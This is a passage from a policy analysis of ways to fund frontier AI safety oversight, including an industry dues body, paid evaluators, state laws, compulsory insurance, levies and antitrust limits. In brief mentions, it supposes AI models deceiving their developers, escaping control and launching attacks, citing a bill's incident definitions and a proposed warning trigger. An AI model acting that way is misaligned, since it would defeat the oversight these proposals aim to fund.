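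During the voluntary phase, a developer that stayed out would save its dues and up to 30 days. It would still be safer whenever the tests caught a rival's dangerous model. Hassabis expects the label "Frontier Lab" to carry prestige, but any developer whose models score highly enough on the benchmarks would qualify for it. That makes the label a weak reason to pay. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, accepts a voluntary start on pragmatic grounds but wants a precise timetable for making the system compulsory, according to Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*

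### How FINRA charges its members

Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to FINRA, so a firm that refuses to pay can lose its business. Members pay an annual charge on their gross revenue, another for each registered employee and a tiny fee on shares they sell. They also pay for some services, such as application reviews. FINRA proposes the rates and has to file any change with the SEC.

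The revenue charge works like income tax, with a different rate for each slice of revenue. Under the schedule in force in 2021, before a series of increases, a brokerage paid $1,200 on its first $1 million. The rate was about 0.26 per cent on revenue between $25 million and $50 million, 0.04 per cent between $100 million and $5 billion, and 0.09 per cent above $25 billion. A brokerage with revenue of $50 million therefore paid about $95,000, or 0.19 per cent, while one with $5 billion paid about $1.9 million, or 0.04 per cent. The smaller brokerage's share was about five times as large, so an AI body that copied these rates would confirm the fears of smaller developers.

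Under the same schedule, a company with revenue of $40 billion a year, as OpenAI had in August, would pay about $22.7 million. That is less than 0.06% of its revenue, but almost as much as all the joint cash contributions with published amounts for 2026, so it could nearly double the common budget.

FINRA has about 3,300 members, while a body for frontier AI developers might have six. If six developers split a budget of $300 million equally, each would pay $50 million, and the body would lose a sixth of its funding if one withdrew. Unless dues were compulsory, each developer could influence the body by threatening to leave, however many independent experts sat on its board.

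They would not remove every conflict of interest. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the brokerages that fund it. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, thinks its fines are so low that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. In its first year with the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", FINRA labelled none, while SLCG Economic Consulting counted at least 13 that deserved the label. SLCG works for lawyers in securities disputes, so it has some interest in finding fault, but zero is still strikingly low given that there are more than 3,000 firms.

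### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Hassabis hoped that the body he proposed would be operating before the end of 2026, with federal backing. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to write a plan for such a body under the SEC. But *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The three companies then decided to go ahead without government oversight.

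OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been discussing a standards body before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown on 12 September, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. OpenAI confirmed the talks three days later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) adds that the companies had approached two former White House advisers, Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar, as possible chief executives. The companies had not decided whether the body would test models itself.

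That decision largely determines the cost. A small staff can write standards for a few million dollars a year, roughly what the Frontier Model Forum already spends. Testing every frontier model would require far more people and computing power. People in the industry told The Information that the federal testing centre lacks the expertise and money to examine the newest models properly, so the Authority could fill a gap.

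As of early December 2026, the three companies do not appear to have launched the Authority or published a formula for its dues. The White House Accord, which they signed in September, has separate deadlines. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes a White House statement from early December about them. The signatories promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Each company can meet both deadlines without paying into a common body.

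An Authority without legal powers has little to withhold from a developer that won't join. Its certificate could become valuable if large customers or insurers began to require it. The auditors it certifies might also refuse to work for companies that ignore its standards, though that would lose them business.

### Developers that hire their own evaluators

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei prefers binding law. He compares frontier models to aircraft and bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Models above a certain size would have to undergo outside tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. An agency or private firms authorised by the government could run the tests, and the government could block a model that failed.

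He doesn't specify who would pay an agency to do it. The FAA gets most of its money from ticket and fuel taxes and the general budget, but it lets approved employees of aircraft manufacturers do much of the certification. Boeing staff did many of the checks on the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019. So a public agency can also end up relying on people paid by the company they are judging.

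Anthropic published a legislative framework with the essay. Under Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, each frontier developer would hire at least one qualified independent evaluator. Quartz (2026) reported that the rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations if the developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. LeoDex's *Anthropic CEO Amodei proposes government authority to block risky AI models* mentions civil penalties based on revenue.

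In October Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress based on this framework. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes the terms. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it. The department could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model, but only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

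The payment rule prevents the crudest kind of bribery, but an evaluator still has a financial reason to please a developer that might hire it again. Suppose an evaluator makes a profit of $3 million a year from one developer. If an unfavourable report cuts the chance of being rehired from 90 to 40 per cent, the report costs the evaluator an expected $1.5 million in the following year, even though its fee for the report is fixed. Registration offers some protection, because an evaluator that covered up a danger could lose the right to work for anyone. Assigning evaluators at random and paying them from a common pool, as researchers did with pollution auditors in Gujarat, would address the incentive more directly.

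*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill introduced in the summer of 2026, also relies on outside audits. It defines "critical safety incidents" to include the theft of a model's weights, loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its own developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI wrote on X, as CNA reported, that Anthropic's draft was "pretty reasonable" but weaker than this bill.

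The FRONTIER Act would also override state laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that nothing ties the override to the new federal duties. If a court struck down the federal rules on transparency, the override would survive, and developers could escape both sets of obligations.

Under all these audit schemes, each developer pays to have its own models checked. An evaluator can recover the cost of a new test from several clients, so some of the money supports shared tools. But nobody has to pay for research that benefits the whole industry, and a developer gains nothing from funding better tests than the law requires.

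Another proposal would have developers give up time instead of money. On 30 November Amodei suggested that Congress consider a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to help develop the next one, as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports. In Gan's model of the AI race, a developer that paused alone for two or three months would lose 5.5 to 8 per cent of what it had at stake, mostly by falling behind its rivals. If everyone paused, each would lose less than 1 per cent. A developer therefore has good reason to want the pause required by law, even if it would never pause alone.

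### What existing laws charge

By late November 2026 Congress had passed none of the bills on frontier AI safety, according to Tam, in *United States*. Several states had passed laws, which mostly require developers to produce documents. Since January 2026 California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It can fine them up to $1 million per violation, but it doesn't charge them dues. An early version of a stricter Californian bill, SB 1047, would have created a state office that could charge developers fees. Legislators removed the office from the bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

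New York comes closest to charging AI developers. Its RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which bills banks and insurers for the cost of supervising them. The amended act appears to let the office bill large frontier developers in the same way. The money would pay for supervision, not common research, but charging it would establish that a state can bill AI developers jointly.

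Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. In Massachusetts, a proposal attached to an economic development bill would require evaluations of the models themselves every four months. *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (Drecksler, 2026) reports that Anthropic supported the proposal, while Google and OpenAI objected. OpenAI wanted the state to copy Illinois. Google argued that companies couldn't know how to comply because no agreed testing standards exist. This objection is fair, and it is also a reason to pay someone to write the standards.

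CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found the same pattern when it compared state bills up to June 2026. The strictest bills failed, and those that became law largely wrote existing industry practice into statute. Such laws can stop developers from abandoning their current precautions, but they won't add much to what companies already spend.

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, the largest online platforms pay the European Commission for supervising them, up to 0.05 per cent of their worldwide net income. A platform that makes a loss pays nothing, however much supervision it needs. AI developers can have tens of billions of dollars in revenue and still lose money, so a fee capped the same way, as a share of net income, might miss some of the largest ones entirely.

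### Compulsory insurance

A government could instead bar developers from releasing frontier models without enough insurance against the harm the models might do. Cristian Trout argued for this in a 2024 paper based on the nuclear industry. He also proposed making developers liable for catastrophes, up to a limit, even if they had not been careless. Without insurance, a company can ignore any damages beyond what it owns. Trout expected insurers to study the danger, monitor their customers and press for stricter regulation, because they would be paying for accidents.

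Ordinary competing insurers would still neglect shared research. In an earlier example, a measure costing $60 million would save each of three developers $40 million, and none of them would pay for it alone. If a different insurer fully covered each developer's losses, each insurer would also refuse to spend $60 million to save $40 million.

Some advocates of compulsory insurance therefore recommend a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers) or a joint pool. A mutual that covered all three developers would save $120 million by spending $60 million on the measure, so it would buy the measure and add $20 million to each member's premium. No member could leave without losing its permission to release models. The mutual would in effect be a research fund with compulsory dues, although the law that created it mentioned only insurance.

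The measures the mutual would buy depend on how much of the harm its members have to compensate. A version of the measure costing $200 million would save members $120 million and outsiders $400 million, so a mutual that covered only its members' own losses would turn it down. If the law made developers liable for half of the outsiders' losses, the measure would save the mutual $320 million, and the mutual would buy it. As in the nuclear system, a cap on liability would reduce the mutual's incentive to prevent the worst accidents.

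A pool of three or six members is also fragile. The American nuclear system, by comparison, spreads the cost of an accident over 95 reactors. Insurers normally survive a bad year because most of their customers don't have accidents at the same time, but AI developers use similar methods and could fail together. An AI pool would probably need a government to cover losses beyond some limit, and taxpayers would then carry part of the risk.

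Private insurers have been slow to cover AI risks. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to about $300 million of cover, though the figure was disputed. By comparison, Anthropic had agreed a month earlier to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books. In November, the newspaper reported that several large American insurers had asked regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Requiring developers to carry insurance would create demand for cover but not the claims record that insurers need to price it, so early premiums might depend mostly on a developer's size and only slightly on how careful it is.

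### Taxes on computing and revenue

Most proposals to tax AI companies would spend the money on something other than safety. In June 2026 Amodei suggested that taxes on AI companies could help pay for income support if AI permanently destroyed large numbers of jobs. A year earlier he had floated a "token tax" of 3 per cent of revenue to share the gains from AI. In 2025 Senator Mark Kelly proposed an industry-financed fund mainly for workers, energy and infrastructure.

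Researchers have tended to propose quotas for safety spending. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues wrote in *Science* in 2024 that large companies and public funders should devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. Each company would decide how to spend its share, so a quota would raise total safety spending without creating a common fund. Companies would also have an incentive to relabel ordinary product work as safety research.

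A levy would avoid that temptation because the money would leave the company. A 0.1 per cent charge on the $725 billion of capital spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned for 2026 would raise $725 million, more than 30 times the joint cash contributions. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the economist Charles Jones (2025), estimates that spending at least 1 per cent of national income a year could be justified, or about $300 billion for the United States, assuming that the spending would reduce the risk substantially. Nobody knows how to spend $300 billion on AI safety today, but researchers could easily use a few hundred million.

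The best base for the levy depends on what a government wants to achieve. Revenue is easy to audit, but a company like Google would have to separate its AI revenue from the rest, and a developer that gives its models away might owe nothing. A charge on the computing power used for training is more closely tied to the danger and would cover free models too. It would also fall on safety research unless the law exempted that work, and an exemption would again require someone to decide what counts as safety research.

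A levy this small would not slow development. A developer that expects a large reward from a month's lead won't give up that lead to save a thousandth of its computing bill. Developers may accept the levy more readily because they can pay it without slowing down, but anyone who thinks speed is the main danger would need a separate rule to limit it.

### Antitrust law

Companies that coordinate how they develop their products risk breaking antitrust law. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* reports that a lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to make their products worse and to improve them more slowly. Amodei has said that the government would have to grant a narrow waiver before companies could discuss pacing. The newsletter suggests that the White House Accord might serve as that waiver, because it commits the signatories to meet regularly about standards.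 But the accord is voluntary, so it can't change the law, and a court could ignore it.

Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's claim that price competition among engineers would endanger the public. It held that a court may not excuse an agreement because competition itself is unsafe. In 1988 the Court refused to shield makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring from antitrust law. They had packed a fire-safety association's annual meeting with new members, who voted to keep plastic pipe out of a widely used code.

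Companies face much less antitrust risk when they fund research together than when they agree to slow down. Under a 1984 federal law, which Congress later widened, companies that notify the government of a joint research venture are liable for only ordinary damages, instead of the usual triple damages, if they lose an antitrust case. A common fund for tests would probably qualify. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill in July 2026 to give an antitrust exemption to AI companies that share information about threats. Neither the 1984 law nor the bill would clearly protect an agreement to delay a model.

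The loss of federal oversight matters most for antitrust liability. Courts have often held that securities regulation displaces antitrust law where the SEC supervises the conduct, which gives FINRA's members some protection when they follow its rules. The Standards Authority would have no such supervisor, so a developer punished for breaking its standards could sue it under antitrust law as a group of competitors.

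### Objections from other companies

Smaller developers have reason to worry about standards that their largest rivals write. According to Mills, critics think that the proposals from Anthropic and OpenAI are partly meant to entrench the leading companies. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, is among those who have objected. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, likewise called Amodei's November proposals "regulatory capture" because large laboratories can absorb fixed costs that the makers of many small custom models cannot.

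The objection applies mainly to costs that don't depend on a company's size. A $10 million evaluation takes 2 per cent of revenue at a company that earns $500 million, but 0.025 per cent at one that earns $40 billion. Hassabis and Anthropic would both exempt developers below a threshold, which would free most of the small companies Sacks has in mind from the rules. But a company's costs would jump when it crossed the threshold. Dues that rise gradually with revenue, together with free tests for new entrants, would reduce that jump at little cost to the large members. In July, Sacks thought Hassabis's idea had merit, at least compared with direct government regulation.

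Cohere's position also suggests that a developer may distrust a group of its rivals and still accept standards that governments help to write. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that in November Cohere joined nine other AI companies and six countries in signing the Paris call for AI safety and security, which commits developers to some independent testing and common technical standards.

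Meta objects to the principle. ETV Bharat reports that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should answer for its own products. That is reasonable for faults that one company can find and fix, but it leaves open who should pay for a test that every developer needs, or for repairing software they all use. Meta did sign the White House Accord, which reflects much the same view.

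Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training AI, calls safety an engineering problem that companies should solve for themselves. Even if he is right, companies could solve it more cheaply by sharing the work, as they do with open-source software. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to dislike proposals for a levy on computing, which would raise the cost of using its chips. A company that sincerely expects no disaster should be more willing to accept dues that stay low unless an agreed warning sign appears, such as a serious attack by an AI agent that has escaped its developer's control. None of the main proposals includes such a trigger.

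### Developers beyond the reach of the bill

A compulsory American scheme could cover foreign companies that wanted American customers. Hassabis would apply his tests to every frontier model, wherever it was built and whether or not its developer publishes the weights (the numbers needed to run it). Access to a large market would then encourage foreign companies to take part, as trade restrictions encouraged countries to join the Montreal Protocol. Kahn points out that this would not influence a foreign government building a model for its own military, since nobody would be trying to sell that model in the United States.

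Open-weight models are harder to deal with. A company abroad can release one online for free, and Americans can download it without the developer making a sale. Regulators could still forbid American cloud companies from hosting an untested model, which would stop most large businesses from using it, but they couldn't recall copies people had already made. Hassabis told Axios that open models might be able to help with cyberattacks, and with far graver biological and nuclear threats, within 18 months.

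A competitor that does not pay still benefits from the payers' research, though this costs the payers little and may even make them safer. It can also take customers from them by releasing earlier and charging less. Dues of a few hundredths of 1 per cent of revenue would hardly affect prices, but a compulsory delay could cost far more. Fear of foreign rivals is therefore a much better argument against a unilateral pause than against a common fund.
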